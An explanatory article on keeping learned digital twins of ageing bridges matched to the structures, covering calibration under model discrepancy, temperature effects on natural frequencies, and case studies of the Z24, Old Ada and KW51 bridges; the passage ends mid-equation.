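# Keeping a learned digital twin matched to an ageing bridge or similar asset over decades

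## What a learned twin of a bridge is and why it stops matching the bridge

A digital twin is a computer simulation of one particular physical object, such as a bridge, an aircraft engine or a battery, that is updated with measurements from that object. Engineers call the object the asset. A bridge's twin describes the bridge as it stands, including its cracks, stiff bearings and past repairs, whereas an ordinary engineering model describes a design. The twin therefore has to change when the bridge does.

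The idea of a digital twin developed in aerospace. Thelen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin*, trace it to the model that NASA engineers on the ground used to test rescue options for Apollo 13. They credit the first documented definition to Michael Grieves, in a 2003 presentation on product life cycle management. They also distinguish the twin from the digital model and the digital shadow, which people often confuse with it. In a digital model, data passes between asset and computer by hand or not at all. In a digital shadow, data flows only from asset to computer. In a digital twin, the computer's output also feeds back to the asset. For a bridge, this happens through an engineer, who reads the forecast and orders an inspection or a repair. The exchange need not run in real time. Lantsoght, Chacon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Bridge Management*,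 argue that many bridge decisions need an update only after an inspection, a load test or an unusual event.

A learned twin is a digital twin whose parameters, or whose whole relation between input and output, are fitted to data. Engineers call the first fit calibration and any later fit recalibration.

A bridge may stand for a century, wearing all the while, but the measurements used to build its twin may cover only a few months or years. *Reliable Bridge Monitoring* (2026), a notice from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, attributes the worsening condition of Germany's bridges to corrosion, material fatigue, rising traffic loads and deferred investment. The difference between the twin's predictions and the bridge's behaviour, called the mismatch, tends to grow unless somebody recalibrates the twin.

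### Physics models, fast substitutes and purely data-driven models

Many bridge twins start from a physics model, usually a finite element model, which divides the structure into thousands of small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics or heat flow for all of them together. The equations are fixed, but some of the numbers in them are uncertain, such as the stiffness of old concrete or how freely a bearing turns. Calibration picks the values that best reproduce the measurements. These are often natural frequencies, the rates at which a structure vibrates freely. They fall when the structure loses stiffness. Alamdari, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Vehicle-Integrated Approach to Digital Twin Deployment for Bridges*, refitted a two-dimensional model of the Old Ada Bridge, a truss bridge in Japan, until it agreed well with the vibration properties measured on site. Because the fitted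 numbers have a physical meaning, engineers can run such a model for a load that the bridge has never carried.

Physics models are slow, though. Simulating one vehicle crossing requires solving the motion of vehicle and bridge together across the whole span, and a search through possible damage needs thousands of crossings. Engineers therefore train a fast substitute, called a surrogate, by running the physics model many times in advance and fitting a neural network to the recorded inputs and outputs. Alamdari and colleagues use a Fourier neural operator, a network that maps one whole function to another. It takes the damage along the span, represented as a loss of bending stiffness over a short stretch, and predicts the bridge's vibration over time. Training minimises the average relative error over the simulated input-output pairs. On their first test case, a 25-metre beam under a two-axle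 vehicle, the trained network runs in a fraction of a second. A second network estimates the place and severity of the damage from the vibration.

Andrés Arcones, Weiser and colleagues point out in *Embedding model-form uncertainty in probabilistic calibration of digital twins for bridges* (2026) that a surrogate, though fast, is reliable only within the range of its training data. It also lacks whatever the physics model left out.

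A purely data-driven model contains no mechanics. A computer fits it to monitoring records, such as how strain at one point varies with temperature and traffic, and software then flags readings that depart from the pattern. It costs less than a detailed physics model, which is one reason many twins rely on it. However, Lantsoght and colleagues explain that a model trained only on the undamaged bridge can detect a change and perhaps locate it, but cannot measure or forecast the damage. Measuring damage also requires records from the damaged state, and owners often have records of only one state.

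### From a strain gauge to a maintenance decision

For example, a strain gauge might be glued to the underside of a steel girder at mid-span. The gauge is a thin metal foil whose electrical resistance changes as the steel beneath it stretches. When a lorry of known weight crosses, software removes spikes from the signal, aligns the clocks of the different sensors and subtracts the slow daily swing due to temperature. The cleaned reading is 110 microstrain, a stretch of 110 millionths of the length. The twin predicts 100 microstrain for the same lorry, so the mismatch is 10 microstrain.

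For a simple girder the mechanics fit on one line:

strain = bending moment × distance from the girder's neutral axis ÷ bending stiffness

The bending moment comes from the lorry's weight and position. The neutral axis is the level in the girder that neither stretches nor shortens. Bending stiffness, written EI, combines the stiffness of the steel (E) with the shape of the cross-section (I). If the calibration may adjust only EI, it can raise the prediction from 100 to 110 only by lowering EI by about 9 per cent.

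Thelen and colleagues call the part of a twin that does this the updating engine. A prediction engine then uses the updated model to forecast how the bridge would respond to conditions such as the heaviest convoy the road authority might permit, or ten more years of corrosion. If the forecast comes near a limit, the engineer orders a closer inspection, restricts vehicle weights or has the girder strengthened. Strengthening changes the bridge, so the twin no longer matches it when the next readings arrive.

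The Kalix Bridge in northern Sweden, a 283.6-metre concrete bridge from 1956, went through most of this sequence shortly before its demolition. According to Lantsoght and colleagues, a 2014 assessment had found that it did not fully comply with current codes, particularly on durability. Engineers loaded the bridge with realistic convoys, recorded strains, displacements, tilt and temperature, and adjusted finite element models to match the measured strains and displacements. They then used the adjusted models to assess the bridge's reserve capacity. Nobody had to keep the twin matched over the following decades, because a replacement bridge already stood alongside.

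### Measurement, model, discrepancy and noise

Most work on calibration rests on an equation that the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001. In words:

measurement = model(parameters) + discrepancy + noise

and in symbols:

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

The measurement y is the gauge's reading of 110 microstrain, and x is the known conditions of that reading, which are the lorry's weight and position, the temperature and the gauge's location. The model η predicts the strain from x, and θ is the uncertain parameters, here the girder's bending stiffness and perhaps the resistance of its bearings.

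The discrepancy δ is the systematic error that remains even with the best possible parameter values, because the model leaves something out. For example, many models omit kerbs and guardrails, which stiffen a deck. Andrés Arcones and colleagues modelled the temperature of the Nibelungenbrücke, a bridge in Worms, Germany, without the pavement or asphalt above the concrete deck, so the model's temperatures can be systematically wrong however well it is tuned. They also count ageing and damage as possible sources of discrepancy when the model does not represent them.

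The noise ε is random scatter, such as electrical interference in the gauge's cable, and it averages out over many crossings. More data of the same sort will not remove the discrepancy.

An engineer observes only the left-hand side of the equation, and the data alone cannot determine how to divide the 110 microstrain among the three unknown quantities. The division depends on what the engineer assumes beforehand about plausible stiffness values, the size and smoothness of the discrepancy, and the quality of the gauge. A correction added to the output also does not carry over to new conditions or unmeasured quantities, so Andrés Arcones and colleagues embed the discrepancy in the parameters instead.

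### Refitting on a batch and updating step by step

Both main ways to recalibrate the model use Bayes' rule. The engineer starts with a range of plausible parameter values, called the prior, and reweights each value by how well the model reproduces the data when it uses that value. The result is called the posterior, and its width shows how uncertain the parameter still is.

Batch recalibration fits a block of data, perhaps a month, all at once and assumes that the parameters stayed constant throughout. A particle filter takes one measurement at a time. It starts with a set of guesses, called particles, such as 1,000 values for the girder's stiffness. When a reading arrives, the filter computes a prediction from each guess and gives more weight to the guesses whose predictions were close to the reading. It then draws a new set of 1,000 in which the heavily weighted guesses appear more often.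 If the stiffness changes, the guesses shift toward the new value.

In *Continuous calibration of a digital twin*, Ward, Choudhary and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches on a farm that grows salad in disused air-raid tunnels 33 metres below London. The farm presents much the same difficulty as a bridge, because its simple physics model of temperature and humidity has parameters that are hard to measure and change without notice. The team fitted two of these parameters, the ventilation rate and the speed of the air inside.

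They began with synthetic data, so they knew the right answer. Over 20 simulated days they took two humidity readings a day, and halfway through they cut the ventilation rate from 4 to 2 air changes per hour. Besides the full batch fit and the particle filter, they tried a compromise, a batch fit on a short window that slides forward one reading at a time.

| Method | Readings per fit | Run time for 40 readings | Estimated ventilation rate |
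|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 40 | 22,572 seconds | One value, midway between 4 and 2 |
| Sliding window | 4 | 6,216 seconds | Drop found, slightly smoothed |
| Particle filter, 1,000 particles | 1 | 786 seconds | Drop found |

The full batch fit assumes a constant ventilation rate, so it returned an average that did not match the true rate at any time. Its run time also grows roughly with the square of the number of readings. The reported times are from an ordinary desktop computer of that period, though Ward and colleagues expect the ratios between methods to hold on a faster one. With a window of two readings the estimates jumped about, and with eight the sudden drop became a gradual slope. Noise mattered more than window length. At a noise level of 10 per cent, about as large as the effect of the ventilation change, the particle filter no longer detected the change.

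The next test used 118 readings from the real farm, taken from August to October 2018. Both step-by-step methods, the sliding window and the particle filter, followed the measured humidity much more closely than a batch fit to the first weeks did. Staff had turned down both ventilation systems during those months, but neither method's ventilation estimate clearly reflected the change. For the later weeks, a batch fit estimated the tunnel's ventilation rate at 5.6 air changes per hour, while the step-by-step methods estimated the same rate at about 3 for most of the time.

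Ward and colleagues warn that the tracked values are the ones that bring the model closest to the data, and they may not be the true ones if the model represents the farm incompletely. The model did not account for air leaking in through doors and lift shafts, or for other events that probably went unrecorded, so the two adjustable parameters became, in their words, "a proxy for all events affecting their values". They suggest running the particle filter continuously and a batch fit from time to time, since only the batch method in their study estimated the discrepancy. They also found that the particle filter's uncertainty kept widening over the three months and would need correcting in longer runs, which matters for a structure that should last decades.

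If a bridge's twin is refitted after every reading, its mismatch with the readings will nearly always be small, because each refit reduces it. A small mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the fitted stiffness is right.

### Four causes behind one changed reading

Return to the girder with its 110 microstrain where the twin gives 100. At least four things could have produced the extra 10.

A strain sensor on a girder may read higher than the twin predicts for several reasons. Summer heat may have softened the asphalt, so that the road surface carries less of a lorry's weight and the girder beneath carries more. Corrosion may have thinned the bottom of the girder, and thinner steel stretches further. A contractor may have replaced a seized bearing, so that the end of the girder can turn as its designer intended and the middle bends more than before. Or the bridge may be unchanged, and the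 sensor's amplifier may be failing, with its output having crept up by a tenth.

A calibration that can adjust only the bending stiffness, EI, lowers it by 9 per cent in all four cases. This describes the corroded girder fairly well. For the hot road surface, it will be wrong by winter. For the new bearing, it wrongly indicates that a bridge that has just improved has lost stiffness, and for the faulty amplifier, it indicates damage that doesn't exist. A cold spell, or a gauge that has begun to read low, may also cancel out the effect of corrosion and leave no mismatch.

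More evidence can separate these causes. A seasonal effect follows temperature and reverses within the year, a repair has a date in the maintenance log, and a failing gauge gives readings that don't match those of its neighbours. But these tests need, respectively, a full year of data, a complete log and a neighbouring gauge that still works, and any of these may be missing. *Implementing bridge model updating for operation and maintenance purposes* (Ye, Kuok and colleagues, 2022), a study of British practice, lists the difficulty of telling weather and traffic effects from physical change among the standing problems of bridge monitoring. It also describes a problem with the baseline, the recorded behaviour against which engineers compare later measurements. Many sensors register only changes since their installation, and nobody may know how much stress or damage an old bridge already had.

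A bridge can lose strength while its twin still matches every measurement, because some damage hardly changes the readings. Several practitioners interviewed by Ye and colleagues doubted that a refitted model would detect corrosion in the steel bars inside concrete. Early corrosion mainly lowers the load at which the bars yield. Losing 5 per cent of their cross-section may have a negligible effect on the bridge's stiffness under everyday traffic. By the time the stiffness has changed enough to measure, an inspector would probably have seen rust stains on the underside of the deck.

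### Tolerance and assurance

Assurance is justified confidence that a twin is good enough for a stated use. The use has to be stated first because an error of 10 microstrain may be harmless in a twin that helps to schedule inspections but unacceptable in one used to clear an exceptionally heavy load to cross.

The UK government's guidance *Digital Twin (official)* (2025) requires by definition that a twin match its counterpart "to a known tolerance and perform without statistical bias", which means that its errors must not be consistently too high or too low. For complex twins, the guidance requires only that the true value lie within a stated range of the prediction, even if that range is wide. One can check this by calculating coverage, the share of measurements that fall inside the twin's stated prediction interval. Under the guidance, a data-trained model counts as a twin only if its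 developers trained it either on a physics-based representation of the asset with known, unbiased uncertainty, or on data from that specific asset.

A twin of an ageing structure also needs a list of its assumptions and a validation envelope, which is the range of conditions within which its developers have shown it to hold. If the asset unexpectedly operates outside the envelope, the guidance calls for an immediate re-assessment of the twin. This rule is easy to apply to temperature, because a thermometer shows when a day is hotter than any in the calibration data, but it is much harder to apply to corrosion, which takes a bridge out of the envelope gradually over years, with no clear date when it crosses the limit.

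Research has fallen well short of this standard. Ye and colleagues surveyed 96 journal papers that fitted models to measurements from bridges in operation. Most did not specifically mention any verification or validation of the updated model, and only about a third tested it against other measurements. The field also had not settled whether a model fitted under ordinary traffic and weather remains valid in a severe storm or an earthquake, when its predictions would matter most.

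### What bridge owners use and what they ask for

Few owners have reached the stage where these problems arise. Lantsoght and colleagues, writing for a working group of the International Association for Bridge Maintenance and Safety, surveyed bridge owners internationally and received usable answers from 63, with the largest groups from the United States, Germany and Chile. Of the 52 who answered the question, 17 said they use digital twins for bridges. Interest was much more common than use, with 41 of 46 wanting to explore twins for individual bridges and 29 of 46 for whole networks. The main worries were complexity and high cost.

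These figures probably overstate how widely twins are used. The working group recruited respondents through its own professional contacts and at presentations, and it acknowledges that people already drawn to twins may be over-represented. The owners also disagreed widely about what counts as a twin. Some would accept a schematic drawing with data on it, and others a three-dimensional model with no measurements. Probably far fewer than 17 run a twin that anyone recalibrates. Most owners want only their present management system with better geometry and sensor data added, so that the right intervention happens at the right time.

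The British study by Ye and colleagues covered fewer people in more depth, through 17 interviews with 19 experts. Ten were owners or operators and nine were consultants, all with at least ten years in the field. Before the interview, only 8 of the 19 had heard of refitting a structural model to sensor data. The owners and operators wanted to know whether the bridge is safe, how long it will stay safe, what is happening in it, and when and how to intervene. Most interviewees were less interested in detecting damage, the aim of much of the research, than in knowing how much load the bridge can still carry.

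Their objections were mostly practical. Repairs already take most of the maintenance budget, and monitoring does not itself improve a bridge. An earlier review cited by Ye and colleagues found a clear benefit to the owner in only 5 of 45 monitoring installations. Sensors often fail long before the bridge does, and a model built in one software package may not run in the next. A British owner who keeps a structural model must also check it for errors and take legal responsibility if something goes wrong, so owners tend to keep the drawings and technical approval documents but not the models.

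## The Z24 and Old Ada bridges: models tested against deliberate damage

To find out whether a model can tell damage from weather, engineers need a bridge they have already monitored through the seasons and are free to damage. In 1998 a European research project had such a bridge, the Z24, which linked the Swiss villages of Koppigen and Utzenstorf across the A1 motorway between Bern and Zürich. Brincker, Andersen and Zhang (2002), in *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, report that it dated from 1963 and had no known structural problems. It had to be replaced because a new railway beside the motorway required a bridge with a longer side span. The Z24 was a hollow concrete girder with a main span of 30 metres and two side spans of 14 metres. Steel cables called tendons compressed the girder lengthwise.

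For most of a year before the damage tests, sensors on the bridge recorded vibration, air temperature, soil temperature and humidity. The air temperature ranged from −9 to 36 °C.

### Fourteen steps of damage

In the summer of 1998, a few months before the demolition, engineers began to damage the bridge. They lowered one pier by 20, then 40, 80 and 95 millimetres to simulate the ground settling beneath it, and then tilted its foundation. After a new reference measurement, they chipped away 12 and then 24 square metres of concrete, simulated a landslide and degraded the concrete hinges. Finally, they broke the anchor heads that hold the ends of the tendons in two steps, and cut tendons in three steps.

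During the night after each step, a team from the Swiss materials laboratory EMPA measured the vibration. Traffic passing under the bridge shook it enough through air pressure alone. The team made nine recordings of 10.9 minutes each, usually with 33 accelerometer channels. A few sensors stayed in place while the team moved the rest along the deck and piers, until the recordings covered 136 points. From these data Brincker and colleagues identified six natural frequencies. Each belongs to a mode, a pattern in which the bridge bends or twists. Three of the six appear here, in hertz (cycles per second):

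| State of the bridge | First | Second | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before damage | 3.88 | 5.02 | 12.70 |
| Pier lowered 20 mm | 3.87 | 5.06 | 12.83 |
| Pier lowered 95 mm | 3.69 | 4.92 | 12.12 |
| Foundation tilted | 3.84 | 4.65 | 12.11 |
| New reference | 3.86 | 4.89 | 12.50 |
| 24 m² of concrete chipped away | 3.86 | 4.87 | 12.29 |
| Concrete hinges degraded | 3.85 | 4.68 | 11.72 |
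| Second set of anchor heads broken | 3.84 | 4.69 | 11.70 |
| Third set of tendons cut | 3.83 | 4.72 | 11.71 |

The first frequency fell by 4.9 per cent when the pier had sunk 95 millimetres, and had almost recovered by the new reference measurement, presumably because cracks opened by the settlement had closed again. The last steps cut three sets of tendons, which give this kind of bridge much of its strength. None of these three frequencies changed by more than 0.03 hertz from its value before the first cut, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on frequencies. Brincker and colleagues caution that frequencies depend on stiffness, not strength, and they expect real monitoring programmes to combine vibration data with inspections and strain measurements.

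They also assumed that temperature had a negligible effect on these results, since the tests took place over a short period with little change in the weather. That assumption would not hold for a bridge monitored in service over decades.

### What frost does to a concrete bridge

Concrete softens slightly as it warms, and a softer beam vibrates more slowly. Xia, Chen and colleagues, in *Temperature Effect on Vibration Properties of Civil Structures*, calculate the effect for a simple beam, whose natural frequencies are

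f = (λ² ÷ 2πl²) × √(EI ÷ μ)

Here λ depends on the supports and the mode, l is the length of the beam, EI is its bending stiffness and μ is its mass per metre. A temperature change δT alters the length, the cross-section and the stiffness of the material. Put together, these give a relative change in frequency of

δf ÷ f = ½ (θ_T + θ_E) δT

where θ_T is the material's thermal expansion per degree and θ_E is the relative change in its stiffness E per degree. For concrete, θ_T is 0.00001 and θ_E is −0.003, so expansion hardly matters and each degree of warming lowers the frequency by about 0.15 per cent. For steel the figure is only about 0.02 per cent.

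By this rule, cooling from 0 to −7 °C should raise the frequencies of a concrete bridge by about 1 per cent. On the Z24, the first two frequencies rose by about 10 per cent. Above freezing they changed only slightly. The first fell as the road surface warmed, and the second rose as the underside of the deck warmed. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022), which uses the same data, attributes the winter rise to stiffening of the deck. Pivetta, Pellegrino and Zanini (2026) explain in *A new frequency-geometry-temperature equation tool for existing PRC bridges* that ice crystals form in the pores of the concrete and in the asphalt, which stiffens the whole structure.

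Frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so a 10 per cent rise in frequency corresponds to a 21 per cent rise in stiffness. Recalibrating a twin during a week of hard frost could therefore raise its girder stiffness by about a fifth.

*On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) reports that, over a whole year, temperature changed the Z24's frequencies by about 30 per cent and damage changed them by about 7 per cent. The damage figure agrees with the largest fall that Brincker and colleagues measured in the second frequency, from 5.02 to 4.65 hertz. The temperature figure is higher than the 10 per cent above because it covers the year's full temperature range rather than seven degrees of frost.

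Other bridges show the same effect. Xia and colleagues cite the Alamosa Canyon Bridge in the United States, where the first three frequencies varied by about 5 to 7 per cent within 24 hours as the deck temperature changed by 22 °C. Deliberate damage had about as much effect on another American bridge, the I-40 over the Rio Grande. Researchers there cut a girder through the middle of its web down to the bottom flange, and the first three frequencies fell by 7.7, 4.1 and 0.3 per cent.

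A twin can allow for frost only if its calibration data include freezing temperatures. Pivetta and colleagues studied 30 prestressed concrete bridges in Italy, all with permanent monitoring systems. Eight had less than 90 days of data. Only seven had recorded any temperature below zero, and the coldest reading was −2.0 °C, so for most of these bridges a twin calibrated on the existing record would have no data on frost. In the pooled data, frequency changed with temperature more than twenty times as steeply below freezing as above it, but they advise using the below-freezing slope only close to 0 °C because so few readings support it.

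### Why a fixed alarm threshold fails

If the Z24's owner had set an alarm for a 5 per cent fall in the first frequency from the summer reference of 3.88 hertz, none of the fourteen damage steps would have triggered it, although the 95-millimetre settlement would have come close, at 3.69 hertz. Frost would have made the settlement even harder to detect. If ice stiffens a damaged bridge by the same proportion as a sound one, the settled bridge's frequency would rise to about 4.06 hertz at −7 °C, above the healthy summer value.

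A tighter threshold produces false alarms instead. After the last tendon cut, the first frequency was 1.3 per cent below the reference. Nine degrees of warming lowers the frequency of an undamaged bridge by the same amount, according to the rule for concrete given above.

The choice of baseline matters too. An owner who installed the system during a frost would have recorded a healthy first frequency of about 4.27 hertz. The thaw would then have lowered it by about 9 per cent. No damage step lowered any of the six frequencies by that much; the largest fall was 8.7 per cent, in the fifth frequency. If ice stiffens sound and damaged bridges alike, a threshold wide enough to allow for the thaw would have missed any of the fourteen damage steps while the frost lasted.

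The threshold therefore has to change with the temperature. Peeters and De Roeck (2001), who ran the year of monitoring, fitted a model of frequency against temperature to data from the healthy bridge, including a winter. Later readings fell outside the model's confidence limits, which revealed the damage. Brincker and colleagues suggest also watching the mode shapes, which respond less to temperature than the frequencies do. On the Z24, the mode shapes changed clearly from the hinge damage onwards.

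### A generative network as detector and twin

Data from the Z24 remain a standard test for new methods more than 25 years after the bridge was demolished. In *A generative adversarial network optimization method for damage detection and digital twinning*, Impraimakis and Palkanoglou (2025) trained a neural network on the data and proposed it as both a damage detector and a digital twin.

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an artificial vibration signal. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and artificial signals and estimates the probability that each one is real. In this version, both also receive a label that marks the signal as healthy or damaged. The discriminator adjusts its parameters to increase the following quantity, and the generator adjusts its own to reduce it:

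E[log D(x|y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z|y)|y))]

In this formula, x is a real signal, y is the label, z is the random input, G is the generator's artificial signal and D is the discriminator's estimated probability. E is an average over many signals. Training settles when the discriminator can do no better than chance.

The damage detector relies on how long this takes. An engineer collects two sets of recordings, labels one "healthy" and the other "damaged" without knowing whether either label is true, and trains the network on both. Training should converge quickly if the bridge was in the same state both times, because the network has little to learn, and should take longer if the bridge changed in between. The method's main attraction is that the engineer needs no prior examples of damage.

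Impraimakis and Palkanoglou compared the undamaged bridge with the bridge after the last tendon cut and found roughly 5,000 training iterations of intense learning. Comparing the undamaged bridge with the eighth test in the series gave roughly 3,000. Two recordings of the undamaged bridge still gave roughly 2,000, while similar comparisons within the eighth and the last tests showed no clear learning period. The count rises with damage when the undamaged bridge is the baseline, but the difference between 2,000 and 3,000 is small for an alarm. Impraimakis and Palkanoglou acknowledge that these networks are notoriously unstable and that slow training can also result from a poor starting point.

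The eighth test is also an odd example of damage. Impraimakis and Palkanoglou label it damaged, but their own list of tests has it as the third reference measurement, which engineers took after the pier tests. By then the first frequency was back within 0.5 per cent of its original value and the second within 2.6 per cent. Some damage probably remained, though much less than a reader would expect from that label.

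As a second check, they trained a classifier to sort signals into healthy and damaged. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time when comparing the sound bridge with the bridge after tendons had been cut. It was right almost 100 per cent of the time when the bridge had not changed but the two sets of signals came from different sensor layouts. They conclude that near-perfect accuracy is a sign the network has learned something unreal, and warn against relying on accuracy alone. A simpler explanation is that the EMPA team moved most of the sensors between recordings, so the classifier could tell the two sets apart by which part of the bridge they came from.

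All the study's recordings came from the damage tests of summer 1998. It used none of the year's monitoring data, so it did not test the method on a season absent from the training data. The main comparisons use a single recording for each state of the bridge, with 65,536 time steps at 100 hertz, or just under 11 minutes. Impraimakis and Palkanoglou cut each recording into 12-second pieces to get enough training examples, but hundreds of pieces from the same 11 minutes contain only one night's weather and traffic. Because the method responds to any difference between two sets of signals, it would probably flag a hard frost as damage. They list different loads, faulty sensors and environmental variability among the things that could make its results wrong.

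The trained network can generate any number of artificial signals that resemble recordings of a bridge state it was trained on, and these are useful for training other detectors. But its inputs do not include temperature, vehicle weight or girder stiffness, so an engineer cannot use it to predict how the bridge would behave in colder weather, under a heavier lorry or after losing another tendon.

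### The Old Ada Bridge: fitting the intact state and the damaged ones

The Old Ada Bridge is one of the few places where anyone can check whether a physics model gets such predictions right. It was a single-lane steel truss with a span of 59.2 metres. According to *Ambient and Vehicle-Induced Vibration Data of a Steel Truss Bridge*, it dated from 1959 and was removed in 2012.

Before the removal, Kim, Chang and colleagues cut halfway through a vertical member at mid-span, then all the way through (*Changes in Modal Parameters of a Steel Truss Bridge*). They then repaired that member and cut all the way through another, about five-eighths of the way along the span.

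Alamdari and colleagues used these measurements to calibrate their two-dimensional model of the bridge. They adjusted nine parameters: a stiffness and a cross-sectional area for each of four groups of members, and a spring at one support to represent friction in the bearing. They did this twice, first with data from the intact bridge alone and then with data from the intact bridge and all three damaged states. The errors in the first three natural frequencies, in per cent, were as follows:

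| Model | State of the bridge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | Intact | 8.24 | 17.65 | 16.65 |
| Uncalibrated | Full cut, five-eighths of span | 8.76 | 14.39 | 29.96 |
| Fitted to intact state only | Intact | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Fitted to all four states | Intact | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Fitted to all four states | Half cut, mid-span | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Fitted to all four states | Full cut, mid-span | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
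| Fitted to all four states | Full cut, five-eighths of span | 0.38 | 0.33 | 2.54 |

The first calibration matched the intact bridge almost perfectly, which is not surprising given that it had nine adjustable parameters to fit three frequencies and the mode shapes. The second calibration was slightly less accurate for the intact bridge, in the first and third frequencies, but matched the damaged states to within 2.54 per cent.

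Alamdari and colleagues conclude that including the damaged states made the model more transferable. That is plausible, but their figures don't establish it. The fall in error from 29.96 to 2.54 per cent compares the second calibration with the uncalibrated model. They don't report how well the model calibrated only on the intact bridge matched the damaged bridge. Owners need that comparison because they will have an intact-only model. The 2.54 per cent figure also doesn't measure prediction, since the model was fitted to data that included the damaged states. A proper test would have left out one damaged state and predicted it from the others.

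An error of 2.54 per cent is also large compared with the change the model has to reproduce. The last cut lowered the measured third frequency by 10.0 per cent, from 9.608 to 8.651 hertz, but in the fitted model it fell by only 7.4 per cent, from 9.583 to 8.871 hertz. The model reproduced only about three-quarters of the drop, even though its calibration data included the damaged state. When the member had been cut only halfway through, the measured frequencies rose slightly, by 0.8 per cent in the third mode, and those of the model hardly changed. An owner watching for falling frequencies would have missed this damage.

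A model can match an intact structure exactly and still be wrong about the damaged one. Suppose two springs side by side hold up a weight, and their combined stiffness is 10 units. The weight's natural frequency depends only on the total stiffness, so a model with stiffnesses of 5 and 5 fits the measurement as well as one with 8 and 2. If the second spring is cut, the first model predicts that the frequency will fall by 29 per cent, and the other predicts a fall of 11 per cent. Repeating the frequency measurement on the intact pair would not show which model is right. In a truss, mode shapes and higher frequencies narrow the choice, but several combinations of member stiffness and bearing friction may still fit the intact bridge about equally well.

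### Damage data that an owner cannot collect

The Z24 and Old Ada bridges could be deliberately damaged for testing because both were due to be removed. The owner of a bridge in service cannot cut through a member to test whether the twin detects the damage. Tomassini, García-Macías and Ubertini (2025), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks*, write that physical testing of full-scale structures is rarely feasible, which leaves simulation as the main alternative. Their method adapts a surrogate trained on one bridge to a similar one. They tested it with real monitoring data from two bridges, but the damage was simulated.

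Simulated damage can test whether an algorithm finds the kind of damage that the model contains, but not whether the model represents damage correctly, because the simulated measurements and the correct answers both come from that model. If the stiffnesses of the two springs are swapped in the model, every damage case computed from it contains the same error.

More monitoring does not fill this gap by itself. Tomassini and colleagues describe a programme by Anas, the Italian road company, to equip 1,000 bridges with vibration sensors by 2026 at a cost of €275 million. The programme will produce much data on bridges in their present condition but probably very little on failing ones. Some researchers hope to pool the few damage records from similar structures, but Tomassini and colleagues warn that differences in geometry, materials, loads and climate can then cause serious misclassification.

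Researchers have therefore begun to set up more bridges that they may damage. *Ponte Moesa Campagnola* (2025) describes another benchmark bridge, which was damaged progressively under controlled conditions. In Germany, the project behind *Monitoring Data of the openLAB Research Bridge* uses a 45-metre research bridge. The researchers plan to record a year of reference behaviour, with and without service loads, and then load the bridge until it is severely damaged. They also plan to damage or manipulate some of the sensors. With such data, engineers can compare methods under known damage and reject those that fail. The owner of a different bridge still has to argue that a method that worked on a test bridge will work on a structure with its own bearings, repairs and winters, where the twin can be checked only against the bridge's present state.

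## The KW51 and Vänersborg bridges: a repair that a learned detector saw and a fracture that it missed

A repair, like deliberate damage, changes a bridge's condition on known dates. KW51 is a 115-metre steel railway bridge between Leuven and Brussels. Its deck hangs from arches and carries two curved tracks. Researchers at KU Leuven monitored it from 2 October 2018 to 15 January 2020. From 15 May to 27 September 2019, contractors strengthened the damaged connections between the bridge's diagonal members and its deck and arches.

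*Physics-informed Multiple-Input Operators for efficient dynamic response prediction of structures* (2025) lists the instruments on KW51: 12 accelerometers on the arches and deck, 12 strain gauges on the deck and diagonals, four more on the rails, and two displacement sensors at the supports. The Leuven team calculated natural frequencies from the vibration data every hour and tracked 14 of them, between 0.5 and 7.1 hertz. *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* (Yan, 2026) reports that the strengthening shifted the frequencies by 0.3 to 2.7 per cent, or 0.02 to 0.19 hertz. Frost alone moved the first two frequencies of the Z24 bridge by about 10 per cent, so nobody could expect to detect a change as small as KW51's without first allowing for the weather.

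### Removing the weather from a frequency

In the usual method, an engineer first picks a reference period and fits a function that predicts each frequency from the weather, for example from steel temperature and air humidity. For each later hour, software predicts the frequencies from that hour's weather and subtracts them from the measured values. It then checks whether the differences are larger than those in the reference period.

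Wittenberg, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Long-Term Profile Monitoring with Application to the KW51 Railway Bridge*, applied the method to three of KW51's frequencies, with temperature as the only weather variable. They fitted smooth curves to the first 200 days, though gaps in the records left fewer than 150 usable days for each frequency. All three curves have a kink between 2 and 3 °C, below which temperature has a stronger effect. Temperature explained 43, 46 and 56 per cent of the variation in the three frequencies, leaving about half to humidity, trains, measurement error and other unrecorded factors.

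Their charts combine each day's remainders into one number and raise an alarm when it passes a limit. Both versions of the chart raised alarms as soon as the strengthening began. Construction work can itself disturb a bridge's vibration, which may partly explain the first alarms, but the numbers were even higher by the end of the repair.

The charts also raised false alarms. Wittenberg and colleagues had set the limits so that an unchanged bridge would cause one false alarm every 370 days on average. One chart produced four during a cold spell between 19 January and 2 February 2019, and the other produced 12 in two clusters, the first during the same cold spell. Those January days were among the 200 days used to fit the curves, and the team had already deleted some extreme readings from the coldest days.

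### Why cold days still raise false alarms

Subtracting the predicted frequency from the measured one corrects only the average. KW51's frequencies are higher in cold weather, but they also scatter more, so a limit based on the whole year's scatter is too tight for a cold day.

Suppose one frequency usually stays within about 0.01 hertz of its prediction in mild weather and 0.03 hertz in frost. On a frosty morning, the reading is 0.03 hertz above the prediction. Dividing this difference by the mild-weather spread and squaring the result gives a score of 9, which looks alarming, but using the frost spread gives a score of 1.

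When several frequencies are monitored, how they vary together also matters. A table called the covariance matrix records how much each frequency varies and how each pair varies together. If eight frequencies normally rise together in the cold, eight high readings on a cold morning are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026), in *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring*, found that the correlations between KW51's frequencies were strongest in cold, humid air and weakest in warm, dry air.

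In a second paper, *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring Through Conditional Covariances* (2026), the same three statisticians therefore let the covariance matrix depend on the weather. They judge each hour by the quantity

d² = (x − m(z))ᵀ Σ(z)⁻¹ (x − m(z))

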